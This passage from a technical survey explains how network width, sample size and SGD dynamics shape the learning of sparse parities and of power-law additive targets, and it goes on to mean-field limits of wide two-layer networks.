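Small as the signal is, it points in the right direction. Take one ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1, so that it is on when at least half the bits are $+1$. The gradient for weight $i$ is, up to sign, the average of $y\,x_i$ over the inputs that switch the neuron on. If bit $i$ is relevant, $x_i$ cancels one factor of the label and leaves a product of $k-1$ bits. If it is irrelevant, $y\,x_i$ is a product of $k+1$ bits. A majority vote correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits: the two correlations are of order $D^{-(k-1)/2}$ and $D^{-(k+1)/2}$. The relevant weights therefore have visibly larger gradients, provided there are about $D^{k-1}$ samples to measure them. For 1,000 bits and $k=3$, that is a million samples. (When $k$ is odd, the neuron also needs an offset, because a plain majority vote has no correlation with products of an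 even number of bits.)

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, call this difference a Fourier gap and use it to prove that SGD can learn parities with a network whose width depends on $k$ but not on $D$. They also trained fifteen kinds of network on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with $k$ from 2 to 4. For every combination of network, input length and $k$, at least 20% of 25 runs succeeded with the best of four learning rates. For most networks, the error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

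The evidence suggests that SGD makes gradual progress during the flat stretch, rather than guessing at random until it hits the answer. The weights on the relevant bits grew steadily while the error did not improve. In a million runs, none finished unusually early, as some would be expected to if SGD were guessing. Runs from the same starting weights but with different data also took similar times.

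In these experiments SGD saw fresh samples at every step, and extra width helped only up to a point. On 40 bits with $k=3$, the number of steps stopped falling once the network was fairly wide. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that little width is necessary when data are plentiful. A variant of SGD that uses mainly the sign of each gradient entry needs about $2^k$ neurons and $D^{k-1}$ samples, ignoring constants in the exponent and logarithms. This matches the statistical-query limit. The paper also cites a method by Suzuki and co-workers that needs only about $D$ samples but $e^D$ neurons, which is about $10^{434}$ for 1,000 bits.

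### Width as parallel search

Edelman and colleagues study the range between those extremes, training the network with many passes over a fixed dataset. Each neuron starts sparse, with $s$ randomly chosen weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. All the weights can change during training.

A neuron is lucky if its $s$ starting bits include all $k$ relevant ones. It then has to find the relevant bits among $s$ candidates instead of $D$, so the Fourier gap is of order $s^{-(k-1)/2}$ and about $s^{k-1}$ samples are enough to detect it. With 1,000 bits, $k=4$ and $s=100$, about one neuron in 10,600 is lucky. Ignoring constants, a lucky neuron needs about a million samples, while a neuron connected to every bit needs a billion. A network with a few tens of thousands of neurons will almost certainly contain a lucky one. If the neurons are sparser, the lucky ones need fewer samples but are rarer,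 so the network has to be wider.

The theorem requires a width of about $(D/s)^k$ and, for even $k$, guarantees that gradient descent reaches a small error in a number of steps that does not depend on $D$. Its sample bound contains an extra factor of $D^2$, which Edelman and colleagues say the learner could avoid by setting small gradient entries to zero. Neurons can also start with fewer than $k$ weights. If a neuron starts with two of four relevant bits, it only has to find the other two. A width of about $(D/k)^2$, or 62,500, then reduces the samples needed to about $D/k$, or 250. For neurons with fewer than $k$ weights, however, the proof shows only that a good subnetwork exists after a single gradient step.

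In the kernel regime, learning a parity takes about $D^k$ samples however wide the network is, because no neuron learns which bits matter. In a parallel search, most neurons contribute nothing, and width raises the chance that one of them starts in a good place. (Initial overlap with the target also decides which neuron learns which component in the next section's targets.)

### Two hundred thousand training runs

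To test the trade-off, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on inputs of 50 to 300 bits, with $k$ equal to 3 or 4. They varied the width from 10 to 100,000 neurons and the dataset size from 100 to a million samples. For each combination, they did 50 runs with ordinary dense starting weights and 50 with two nonzero weights per neuron. A run succeeded if it reached a test error of 10% or less within 100,000 steps. In total they did about 200,000 runs, which averaged ten seconds each.

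Wide networks succeeded with far fewer than $D^k$ samples, and the number of samples needed fell as width grew. At some dataset sizes, increasing the width alone raised the success rate from 0% to 100%. Adding neurons never reduced the success rate by more than chance would explain. The largest dip Edelman and colleagues mention is from 98% to 96%, for 100 bits, $k=4$ and 2,000 samples. Classical bounds predict that wider networks need more samples, since the widest networks could easily have memorized their training sets. Wider networks also needed fewer steps.

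Sparse starting weights also helped, and for large $D$, networks that started with them solved some problems that networks with dense starting weights did not. Two nonzero weights per neuron worked best, though Edelman and colleagues say they do not fully understand why.

More data, by contrast, did not always help. As the dataset grew, some networks began to succeed, then failed, then succeeded again, though wider networks did not have this problem. Edelman and colleagues offer no explanation, but they found that the dataset sizes at which this happened were sensitive to the strength of weight decay. They also warn that the grid is too coarse to measure how the smallest sufficient dataset scales with width and $D$, so the runs support the trade-off but not its exact exponents.

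### Tables of real data

Real tabular datasets, such as credit records, resemble parity in some ways. Often only a few columns matter, and the label can change abruptly with their values. Neural networks tend to do worse on such data than random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees.

Edelman and colleagues compared networks and forests on 16 classification tasks. The networks had one to three hidden layers and widths of up to 30,000, or 100,000 on the smaller datasets. They tuned the forests too, and repeated each setting 100 times on the full training data and on random fractions of it. The networks' error fell almost steadily with width, and sparse starting weights sometimes reduced it further, mostly on small samples. For each method, the table gives the number of tasks on which its best model had the lower median test error.

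| Share of the training data | Network better | Random forest better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 2 | 14 | 0 |

The networks' clearest win over random forests was on a dataset of forest cover types, where their error was 6.3% against the random forests' 19.1%. Many of the other differences are smaller than one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. The random forests' lead grows as the amount of data shrinks, even though a parallel search for the relevant columns should help networks most when data are scarce. On small tables, the results are good evidence that wide networks beat narrow ones, but weak evidence that width makes networks a better choice than random forests.

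### Effective width and the frontier

The number of neurons is an imperfect measure of how much a network searches in parallel, because neurons may duplicate one another. Singh and colleagues instead use effective width, the smallest number $R$ of functions whose weighted sums come within a set tolerance of every neuron's output. A thousand copies of the same neuron have an effective width of 1.

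The same weights determine a neuron's output and its gradient, so a layer with a small effective width can also make only a few distinct measurements. For parities, the number is about $RD$, since each neuron has a gradient entry for every bit. Each measurement can detect at most about $N$ parities, and there are about $D^k$ of them, ignoring constants. Training can start only if $RD\cdot N$ is at least $D^k$, so

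$$N\,R\;\gtrsim\;D^{k-1}.$$

Below this frontier, the gradients can look the same for two different parities, and a learner that changes its hidden weights only in response to a detectable gradient never changes them.

Singh and colleagues also construct networks that reach the frontier, apart from logarithms. Each neuron reads a pool of $s$ bits, and the pools overlap enough that every set of $k-1$ bits lies inside at least one. That is sufficient because a neuron's gradient includes entries for bits outside its pool, so the pool does not have to contain the last relevant bit. About $(D/s)^{k-1}$ neurons cover every case, and about $s^{k-1}$ samples make the signal visible. For 1,000 bits and $k=3$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the product of width and samples has to be about a million:

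| Effective width $R$ | Bits per pool | Samples $N$ | $R/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

A network of effective width 100 therefore needs about 10,000 samples, and one of effective width 1,000 needs about 1,000. Three neurons can express the target, so the width needed to find a function can be hundreds of times the width needed to express it.

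The formula overstates how firmly the frontier is established. The theorems cover gradients with worst-case errors, and the conversion from errors to a number of samples is exact only while the hidden weights stay fixed. The measure of width that gives $D^{k-1}$ also ignores the signs of the weights. If the measure includes the signs, Singh and colleagues can prove only that $NR$ is at least about $D^{k-2}$, which is 1,000 in the example instead of a million. They conjecture that the measure that ignores signs is the relevant one for ordinary training.

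### When a wide network fits its sample too soon

The last column of the table matters because the output layer learns too. The labels of $N$ samples form a list of $N$ numbers, and the untrained hidden neurons can reproduce about $R$ independent directions in the space of such lists. Because the starting weights do not depend on the parity, output weights of moderate size can match only about a fraction $R/N$ of the labels, or 1% with an effective width of 100 and 10,000 samples. Fitting the rest would require amplifying tiny differences between neurons. Singh and colleagues show that for most parities the absolute values of the output weights would have to sum to about $N\sqrt D$, or 316,000 here, ignoring constants. The network is unlikely to memorize its sample this way, so training has time to adjust the hidden neurons to the relevant bits.

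Once the effective width exceeds the number of samples, this protection can disappear. The output layer may then be able to fit every label using the starting features. Singh and colleagues suggest that this quick fit removes the errors the hidden neurons would have learned from, so the network is right on its training data but no better than chance on new inputs. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) describes such a solution for sparse parity as dense and specific to the sample, because it uses many incidental patterns in the irrelevant bits. If training continues, the network may still find the parity much later, a delay called grokking. Edelman and colleagues saw it in runs with barely enough data.

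Singh and colleagues tested the theory on parities with $k=3$. For inputs of 5 to 11 bits, they summed a network's effective width over all training steps until it reached a given accuracy, and the totals grew roughly as $D^2$, as the frontier predicts. On 10 bits, networks with a larger effective width fit the training data in proportionally fewer steps. The number of steps needed to reach a given test accuracy fell only up to a certain width, beyond which even the fastest networks took longer. Strong weight decay kept networks closest to the frontier.

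These problems are tiny, since 11 bits allow only 165 parities with $k=3$. Singh and colleagues also varied effective width by changing the scale of the starting weights, and large starting weights can push a network of any width toward the kernel regime. This may partly explain why the widest networks were slow to generalize, whereas extra neurons never hurt in Edelman and colleagues' much larger grid, which used weight decay throughout.

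### Most of the neurons matter only during the search

After training, a network may no longer need most of its width. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, looked for the smallest part of a trained network that still computed a three-bit parity. This part had six neurons in three runs and eight in the other two. A textbook construction uses eight, one for each pattern of three bits, and they derived a variant that needs only six.

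Edelman and colleagues trained a 100-neuron network to learn the parity of $k=5$ out of 50 bits, kept the five neurons with the largest weights, and reset those neurons' weights to their original starting values. The five neurons performed poorly after the reset, but they learned the parity quickly when retrained on their own. Most sets of five neurons with new random starting weights did not. The other 95 neurons were useful because nobody could have known in advance which five to keep.

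This may be one reason why a compressed large network often beats a small one trained from scratch. But the larger network's advantage depends on the amount of data. With a million samples, the frontier for 1,000 bits and $k=3$ falls to an effective width of about 1, and a network needs few neurons beyond those that express the parity.

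## Targets with many components of unequal strength

A sparse parity is a single pattern, and a network that has found it can do without most of its neurons. Extra width stays useful after training if the target is instead a sum of many patterns, some much stronger than others, and the network needs a separate neuron for each one it learns. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, prove that the risk on such a target falls as a power law in the width. They wanted to explain how the smooth loss curves of large models could arise from many skills that each appear suddenly.

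### The target and the student

The target is a sum of $P$ neurons, which they call an additive model:

$$f^*(x)=\sum_{p=1}^{P}a_p\,\sigma(\langle v_p,x\rangle),\qquad a_p\propto p^{-\beta}.$$

The $d$ inputs are independent standard Gaussians, and the labels have no noise. The directions $v_p$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so the components are uncorrelated. The strengths $a_p$ are scaled to make their squares sum to 1, so component $p$ accounts for a share $a_p^2$ of the target's variance. With $\beta=0.8$ and a very large $P$, the first component accounts for 44% of the variance and the next nine for 38%.

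How hard a single component is to find depends on the neuron function $\sigma$. Any reasonable $\sigma$ is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated when their input is Gaussian. Up to scale, those of degree 1 to 4 are $z$, $z^2-1$, $z^3-3z$ and $z^4-6z^2+3$. The information exponent of $\sigma$ is the lowest degree above 0 with a nonzero weight in this sum. It is 1 for a ReLU, 2 for an absolute value and 4 for $z^4-6z^2+3$.

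If $\sigma$ is the Hermite polynomial of degree 4, the correlation between a student neuron and a target component is the fourth power of their overlap (the inner product of their directions). In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically have an overlap of about 0.1, so the correlation is about 0.0001. If $\sigma$ had information exponent 1, the correlation would be of order 0.1. Ren and colleagues assume that $\sigma$ is even and has an information exponent above 2, so every component is hard to find at the start of training.

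The student has $m$ neurons:

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\|w_k\|^2\,\sigma(\langle \bar w_k,x\rangle),\qquad \bar w_k=\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|}.$$

The direction of $w_k$ determines what the neuron responds to, and the squared length of $w_k$ is the output weight. SGD on $w_k$ therefore trains both layers at once. The vectors start with random directions and very small lengths, and each SGD step uses one fresh sample.

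### A long plateau and a sudden gain

Take one component of strength $a$ and one student neuron, with $\sigma$ the degree-4 polynomial and unlimited data. Let $u$ be the squared overlap between them. While $u$ is small, gradient descent changes it at a rate of about $8au^2$, which gives

$$u(t)=\frac{u(0)}{1-8a\,u(0)\,t}.$$

The denominator reaches zero at $t=1/(8a\,u(0))$. With 2,048 inputs, $u(0)$ is typically about 0.0005. Halfway to that time, $u$ has only doubled. After 90% of the wait it has grown tenfold, and after 99% a hundredfold, to about 0.05. Almost all of the alignment happens right at the end. (The formula stops being accurate there, because the growth slows as $u$ approaches 1.)

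The neuron's length hardly changes while the neuron is badly aligned, because growing would barely reduce the loss. Once the direction is right, the squared length quickly rises to $a$. The loss therefore stays flat for a long time and then drops by the component's share of the variance.

A component has a shorter plateau if it is stronger or if a student neuron happens to start close to it. Doubling either the component's strength or the initial squared overlap halves the plateau's length.

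### One neuron for each component

With many components and many neurons, every neuron starts with a small overlap with every component. When the information exponent is high, the pull of a component on a neuron depends on a high power of their overlap. As a neuron learns one component, the combined pull of the others is therefore negligible as long as $P$ is small compared with $d$.

For the degree-4 polynomial, the first component learned is the one in the neuron-component pair with the largest product of strength and initial squared overlap. With a higher information exponent, the product uses a higher power of the overlap. Other neurons also turn toward the same component, but they are still far from aligned when the first neuron suddenly finishes aligning. If another neuron's squared overlap starts 10% lower, it has grown only tenfold by then, to about 0.004 with 2,048 inputs.

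At that point the student already reproduces the component, so the component no longer contributes to the loss or affects the rival neuron. The rival's overlaps with the remaining components have barely changed, so it can still learn one of them. The next component learned is again the one in the best remaining pair. Ren and colleagues compare this to deflation, in which an algorithm subtracts each pattern it finds before looking for the next. Components generally appear in order of strength, but a weaker one can come before a slightly stronger one if a neuron happens to start with a large overlap with it.

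In earlier work, Oko and co-workers trained the hidden layer first, with a loss that rewards only correlation with the labels, so the strong components never drop out. A neuron then learns a weak component only if its initial overlap with that component is exceptionally large. Their guarantee requires a width of $P$ raised to a power proportional to $1/a_{\min}$, where $a_{\min}$ is the smallest strength. With 100 components and $\beta=0.8$, $a_{\min}$ is about 0.017, so the exponent is of order 60. Training both layers together removes the problem.

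Surplus neurons do no harm here because the theorem guarantees that those without a component keep almost zero length. In Xu and Du's example, by contrast, surplus neurons that shared a teacher's direction slowed the last stage of training. The tiny starting lengths and the assumption of fresh data at every step both matter for the theorem's result.

### Adding up the components that remain

A neuron can match only one direction, so a student with $m$ neurons can recover at most $m$ components. Ren and colleagues prove that about $M\log M$ neurons are enough for SGD to recover $M$ components, so $m$ neurons recover about $m/\log m$, which is close to the limit.

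The logarithm comes from the neurons' random initialization. With exactly one neuron per component, the last component would get whichever neuron remained. That neuron's overlap with the component could be close to zero, which would make the plateau extremely long. With about $\log M$ neurons per component, each of the $M$ components very likely gets a neuron with a squared overlap of at least $(\log M)/d$.

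The risk that remains is the variance of the components that no neuron has learned:

$$\sum_{q>M}q^{-2\beta}\;\approx\;\int_M^\infty s^{-2\beta}\,ds=\frac{M^{1-2\beta}}{2\beta-1}.$$

If $\beta$ is above $\tfrac12$, this falls as a power of the width, $m^{1-2\beta}$, up to logarithms. For $\beta=0.8$ and a very large $P$, the shares are:

| Components recovered | Share of the variance left |
|---|---|
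| 1 | 56% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 100 | 4.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.2% |

Each tenfold increase in width cuts the floor about fourfold, since $10^{0.6}\approx4$. The logarithm reduces this a little at realistic sizes, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 neurons raises $m/\log m$ about 7.5 times and cuts the floor by a factor of 3.4. The gain depends strongly on how fast the strengths fall. Ignoring the logarithm, ten times the width cuts the floor by a factor of only 1.6 when $\beta=0.6$ and by a factor of 10 when $\beta=1$.

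Ren and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, so the narrower student does have a higher risk. This is much better evidence for the richer-function explanation than the 2018 theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues, which left open whether a narrower network might do just as well.

### Choosing the width for a given amount of compute

The plateaus also determine how the loss falls during training. If the neurons have about the same initial overlaps, the wait for component $p$ is proportional to $1/a_p$, or $p^{\beta}$. After $t$ steps with a fixed step size, the student has therefore learned about $t^{1/\beta}$ components, provided it has enough neurons. Substituting this number for $M$ in the tail formula gives a loss proportional to $t^{(1-2\beta)/\beta}$. For a student of width $m$, and ignoring logarithms and the dependence on $d$, the two limits add up:

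$$\text{loss}\;\approx\;m^{1-2\beta}+t^{(1-2\beta)/\beta}.$$

For $\beta=0.8$ the exponents are $-0.6$ and $-0.75$. A large student learns each component in a jump, but its loss curve is smooth because each jump is a small part of the total and the jumps are spread over a wide range of times.

The computation needed for training is proportional to $C=mt$, the width times the number of steps. At the best split the two terms are equal, so $m=t^{1/\beta}$. It follows that

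$$m\sim C^{1/(1+\beta)},\qquad \text{loss}\sim C^{(1-2\beta)/(1+\beta)}.$$

With $\beta=0.8$, the loss falls as $C^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times the compute, with about 3.2 times as many neurons and 2.5 times as many steps. If the student is too narrow, it gets to the lowest loss it can reach before training ends, and the remaining steps don't help. A student that is too wide still has unused neurons when training ends.

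Ren and colleagues tested this with 2,048 inputs, 1,024 components, $\beta=0.8$ and the degree-4 polynomial. They trained students of several widths by gradient descent with a fixed step size. The loss fell in steps, then followed a smooth power law, and leveled off at a floor set by the width. As compute increased, the lowest loss fell slightly faster than predicted.

The difference arises because the formula sums over infinitely many components, while this target has 1,024. If a student recovers 500 of them, the formula's infinite tail is almost three times as large as the sum over the 524 that remain.

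The simulation used the population loss, so it tests the laws for width and training time but not the one for data.

### When steps or samples run out

Suppose a student has had enough steps to learn 100 components. Making it wide enough to recover 1,000 will not help, because the other 900 are still on their plateaus. A wider student starts with slightly better overlaps, since the best of many random directions is closer to any given component, but this advantage grows only logarithmically with width. So extra neurons cannot replace much data here, unlike in the sparse parity problem.

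Data can limit learning more than training time does. Each SGD step uses one sample, which adds noise that can overwhelm a small overlap. For the degree-4 polynomial, the noise stays below the starting squared overlap of about $1/d$ only if the step size $\eta$ is at most of order $a/d^2$, where $a$ is the component's strength. Learning the component takes about $d/(a\eta)$ steps, so it takes about $d^3/a^2$ samples at the largest allowed step size. With a general information exponent $k_*$, the power of $d$ is $k_*-1$, which Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath had proved for a single neuron in 2021. Ren and colleagues' proof needs an even smaller step size, by a factor polynomial in $P$ and $m$, so that noise doesn't determine which of two nearly tied neurons learns a component first.

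A component with half the strength therefore takes twice as long if the step size is fixed, but it needs four times as many samples if the step size is tuned to it. With $n$ samples and the best step size for that $n$, the number of components within reach grows as $n^{1/(2\beta)}$, and

$$\text{loss}\;\approx\;m^{1-2\beta}+n^{(1-2\beta)/(2\beta)},$$

again leaving out factors of $d$ and $P$. The step size is then too large for the weaker components, which SGD never learns, but their noise does not disturb the stronger ones. With $\beta=0.8$, ten times the data brings about 4.2 times as many components within reach and cuts the loss by a factor of 2.4. Neurons beyond that number are idle.

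The data law also changes how the loss scales with compute $C$. Balancing the law's two terms as before gives a loss proportional to $C^{-0.23}$ for $\beta=0.8$. The better exponent of $-1/3$ applies only while the step size can stay fixed.

### Quadratic neurons and flat strengths

*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2025) studies the same kind of target with $\sigma(z)=z^2-1$, which has information exponent 2. The components interfere with one another, so the argument about separate races no longer works. The paper instead tracks a matrix that measures how much of each target direction lies in the span of the student's neurons. Individual neurons need not match individual components, because a quadratic network computes the same function after any rotation of its neurons among themselves.

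The laws for width, $m^{1-2\beta}$, and for training time are the same. The width needs no extra logarithmic factor either, because a student with $m$ neurons fits the $m$ strongest components. The plateaus are much shorter, since the time to find a component grows only as $\log d$ instead of as a power of $d$. When $\beta$ is above $\tfrac12$, about $d$ samples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, while kernel methods need about $d^2$. The theorem for SGD covers a procedure that keeps the neurons perpendicular and of equal length, then adjusts the lengths in a separate final stage. In a simulation with 3,200 inputs and 2,400 components, plain SGD also produced a power law.

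When the strengths fall more slowly, with $\beta$ below $\tfrac12$, the many weak components hold a large share of the target's variance, and a student of width $m$ leaves a share of about $1-(m/P)^{1-2\beta}$ unexplained. With $\beta=0.25$, a student with a quarter as many neurons as the target leaves about half the variance unexplained. The unexplained share reaches zero only when the student is as wide as the target, and it does not follow a power law in the width.

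### The best that any method can do with the data

Two papers study the lowest error that any method can reach with $n$ noisy samples. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) covers even components with a quadratic part. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) covers components without a quadratic part, in a target whose width is proportional to the number of inputs.

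Both arrive at the same picture. Learning a direction means estimating $d$ numbers from noisy data, which adds an error of about $d/n$. Leaving out component $p$ adds an error of about $a_p^2$. A component therefore becomes learnable roughly when $p^{-2\beta}$ exceeds $d/n$, so the number of learnable components is

$$P_{\text{eff}}\approx\Big(\frac nd\Big)^{1/(2\beta)},$$

and the total error is about $P_{\text{eff}}\,d/n$. With $\beta=0.8$, 1,000 inputs and a million samples, about 75 components are learnable, ignoring constants. Ten million samples raise this to about 316. Once all the components are learnable, more data only sharpens the estimates, and the error falls as $1/n$. With 100 components, that takes about 1.6 million samples.

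The table compares the exponents for $\beta=0.8$.

| Study | Neuron function | Error as student width $m$ grows | Error as samples $n$ grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | Even, information exponent above 2 | $m^{-0.6}$ | $n^{-0.375}$ with the best step size |
| Ben Arous and colleagues | Quadratic | $m^{-0.6}$ | $n^{-0.75}$ at a fixed step size |
| Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues | Even, with a quadratic part | No law; the network only has to be wide enough | $n^{-0.375}$, then $n^{-1}$ |
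| Nguyen and Barbier | No quadratic part | $m^{-0.6}$ up to a critical width, then rising | $n^{-0.375}$, then $n^{-1}$ |

The exponent of $-0.75$ for quadratic networks does not improve on the limit from the two later studies. The quadratic-network study uses labels without noise, and its theorem fixes the student's width while $d$ grows, so the student learns only a fixed number of components. The step size is small enough for all of these components from the start, so SGD uses more samples than it needs to learn the strong ones. The error falls faster because it is higher than necessary early in training.

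Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues prove that a fairly simple method reaches the best rate. It weights the inputs by a function of their labels and takes the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix as the target's directions. It then gives the hidden neurons random combinations of those directions and trains the output layer by ridge regression. In their experiments with ten components and $\beta=1$, the error switched from the slower rate to the faster one at about 100 samples per input, as predicted.

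For components without a quadratic part, such as the degree-4 polynomial, the best efficient algorithm that Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues analyze needs about $p^{4\beta}d$ samples to find component $p$, instead of $p^{2\beta}d$. With $\beta=0.8$, the error then falls only as $n^{-0.19}$. This exponent is worse than SGD's in Ren and colleagues' setting, but the algorithm needs far less data. With 1,000 inputs, it finds the tenth component from about 1.6 million samples, while one-pass SGD needs about 40 billion, ignoring constants. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues expect that the minimum amount of data required is unaffected, which would mean that no known efficient method can use the data fully.

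Nguyen and Barbier's derivation is heuristic. Their simulations closely match its predicted errors, but they don't test the predicted number of learnable components because they started with the learnable directions already in place.

### A width beyond which the error rises

Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary students with Adam, a common variant of SGD. The target had 200 inputs and 100 neurons with $\beta=1$, and the students made 10,000 passes over a fixed set of slightly noisy samples. The test error fell with width at about the predicted rate up to a critical width, then rose. With 40,000 samples, a student narrower than the target did better than one as wide as the target.

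The amount of data determines how many components a student can learn. A student with more neurons than that uses the extra ones to fit noise, including the contribution of the weak components, which looks like noise at that sample size. A student with about $P_{\text{eff}}$ neurons has no extra ones to fit noise with. Nguyen and Barbier suggest using the formula to choose a width from the amount of data instead of training students of many sizes. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives about 3.2 times as many neurons for ten times the data. Using it in practice would first require estimating $\beta$.

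Ren and colleagues' student networks avoid this problem because they see each sample only once, the labels are noiseless, and the surplus neurons never grow. On a fixed dataset, a penalty on the weights can have much the same effect. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes quadratic networks with at least as many neurons as inputs, trained on noisy data with weight decay. With the best weight decay, the error falls as $(n/d)^{-1+1/(2\beta)}$, the same rate as above, even though the network is far wider than the number of learnable components. With weight decay that is too weak, the error first falls at that rate and then rises. For $\beta=0.8$ and 1,000 inputs, it starts rising at about 35,000 samples and peaks at about a million, ignoring constants. This fits Girardin and colleagues' finding that limiting the width and tuning the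 penalty worked equally well in narrower quadratic networks.

Their derivation extends equations beyond the range in which anyone has proved them, though the simulations match closely.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Ren and colleagues' theorem requires $P$ to be tiny compared with $d$. For $\beta=0.8$ and a student that learns every component, the condition is roughly $d > P^{28}$, ignoring constants and logarithms, so ten components would need about $10^{28}$ inputs. The simulation still followed the law with half as many components as inputs, which suggests that the proof requires a larger $d$ than the law does.

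The result would change more if the strengths were equal. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (Zhou, Barbier and Goldt, 2026) studies a student and a teacher of the same width, proportional to the number of inputs, with equal output weights. The student first learns the linear and quadratic parts of the target collectively, without any of its neurons aligning with a particular teacher neuron. Much later, a substantial fraction of the neurons align with individual teacher neurons at about the same time. The loss falls in a few distinct stages because there are no differences in strength to spread out the times at which the neurons align.

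The Gaussian inputs and perpendicular directions are also idealizations. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that correlations between the relevant directions of the input can lower the effective information exponent and speed up learning, so plateaus may be shorter on real data than the theory predicts.

The components in all these targets are also simple functions of the raw input. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues, 2026) replaces each component with the square of a hidden polynomial of degree $q$. A layer-by-layer method recovers the $i$-th polynomial from about $d^q i^{2\beta}$ samples, where $d$ is the number of inputs, and the error is again the sum of the squared strengths of the components not yet recovered. A kernel method needs more than $d^{2q}$ samples to start learning. With $d=100$ and $q=2$, ignoring constants, the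 kernel method needs more than 100 million samples to start learning, while the layer-by-layer method recovers the strongest polynomial from about 10,000.

The polynomials still do not depend on one another, so a learner could recover any of them without the rest. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) raises this objection to the additive picture of skills in general. If one skill is a prerequisite for another, the order of learning depends on more than strength, and a weak component that many others rely on could affect the final loss by far more than its own share of the variance.

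## Networks of infinite width

A student that learns one component per neuron keeps improving as it widens, provided it has enough training steps and samples. For a network with unlimited neurons, the universal approximation theorem guarantees only that the network can express the target function. What it learns depends on how its output scales with width. One scaling turns the infinitely wide network into a kernel method, while another leads to the mean-field limit, in which the neurons still learn features.

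### A network as a distribution over neurons

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, write the network's output as an average over its neurons:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i,x\rangle+b_i).$$

A network's output depends only on how its neurons are distributed over the possible settings $\theta=(a,w,b)$, because their order is irrelevant. A ten-neuron network is a distribution $\rho$ with a tenth of its mass at each of ten points. An infinitely wide network can have any distribution, and its output $f_\rho(x)$ is the average neuron output under $\rho$.

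The risk is convex in the distribution over neurons, because mixing two distributions equally averages their outputs, and the squared error of an average is at most the average of the squared errors. Mei and colleagues also show that the risk of the best $m$-neuron network is within $K/m$ of the risk of the best infinitely wide one, where $K$ bounds the mean squared output of a neuron in the best distribution. Unless $K$ is huge, a large finite network can express almost everything that an infinite one can.

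Convexity does not make training easy, because gradient descent cannot jump from one distribution to another. It has to move each neuron continuously. Define

$$\Psi(\theta;\rho)=\mathbb E\big[(f_\rho(x)-y)\,a\,\sigma(\langle w,x\rangle+b)\big],$$

which is negative where an extra neuron with setting $\theta$ would reduce the error. With many neurons and small steps, each neuron slides down the slope of $\Psi$, and the distribution follows the equation

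$$\partial_t\rho_t=2\,\nabla_\theta\cdot\big(\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\Psi(\theta;\rho_t)\big).$$

Training moves neurons but never creates or removes them. If 30% of them are in one cluster, that share changes only if neurons move into or out of the cluster. Training stops when the gradient of $\Psi$ is zero at every neuron, whereas in the best distribution every neuron is at a global minimum of $\Psi$.

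Training can therefore stall before it reaches a low risk, even in a very wide network. Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons to separate two classes of Gaussian points that differ only in their spread. Each neuron's response fell and then rose as its input increased. SGD reached a low risk from one scale of starting weights but settled at a high risk from another, and the equation predicted both outcomes.

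### Convergence to the best function, eventually

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, give conditions under which an infinitely wide network cannot settle at a bad distribution. Apart from technical regularity, the main ones are:

- The loss is convex in the network's output.
- The neurons are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all of a neuron's parameters by $\lambda$ multiplies its output by $\lambda^2$. Doubling $a$, $w$ and $b$ quadruples a ReLU neuron's output.
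- The starting distribution is spread out, so that it has neurons in every direction. A distribution that fills a whole sphere around the origin qualifies.
- The distribution converges to some limit as training continues.

Under these conditions, the limit is a global minimum of the loss. Finite networks whose initial neurons approximate the same distribution also approach that minimum as width and training time both grow.

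To see why, suppose the distribution settled somewhere worse. Then $\Psi$ would be negative in some direction, so a neuron pointing that way would help. By homogeneity, doubling the neuron makes $\Psi$ four times as negative, so neurons in that direction would keep growing. There are always some, because a continuous motion cannot tear a hole in a distribution that surrounds the origin. But a distribution with a growing group of neurons has not settled, which contradicts the assumption. (A ReLU's corner leaves some gradients undefined, so the theorem strictly covers ReLU networks with a slightly different parameterization. A separate version covers S-shaped neurons.)

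The argument shows that the neurons escape, but it gives no bound on training time because it assumes convergence instead of proving it. It also doesn't establish how wide a finite network must be, because it requires neurons in every direction, which only an infinite network can have. With 100 inputs, only about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60° of a given one. Mei and colleagues prove convergence for SGD with added noise, in a time that does not depend on width, but their proof suggests that this time can be exponential in the number of parameters per neuron. If SGD uses a fresh sample at each step, a bound on training time also limits the number of samples needed. Without such a bound, the theorem does not establish which targets an infinite network learns from a realistic dataset.

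In small experiments the required width was modest. Chizat and Bach trained students on a four-neuron ReLU teacher with two parameters per neuron direction. Students with 5 neurons failed, while those with 10 and 100 succeeded. Similarly, a few surplus neurons removed most failures in Safran and Shamir's student networks.

### Two scalings, two limits

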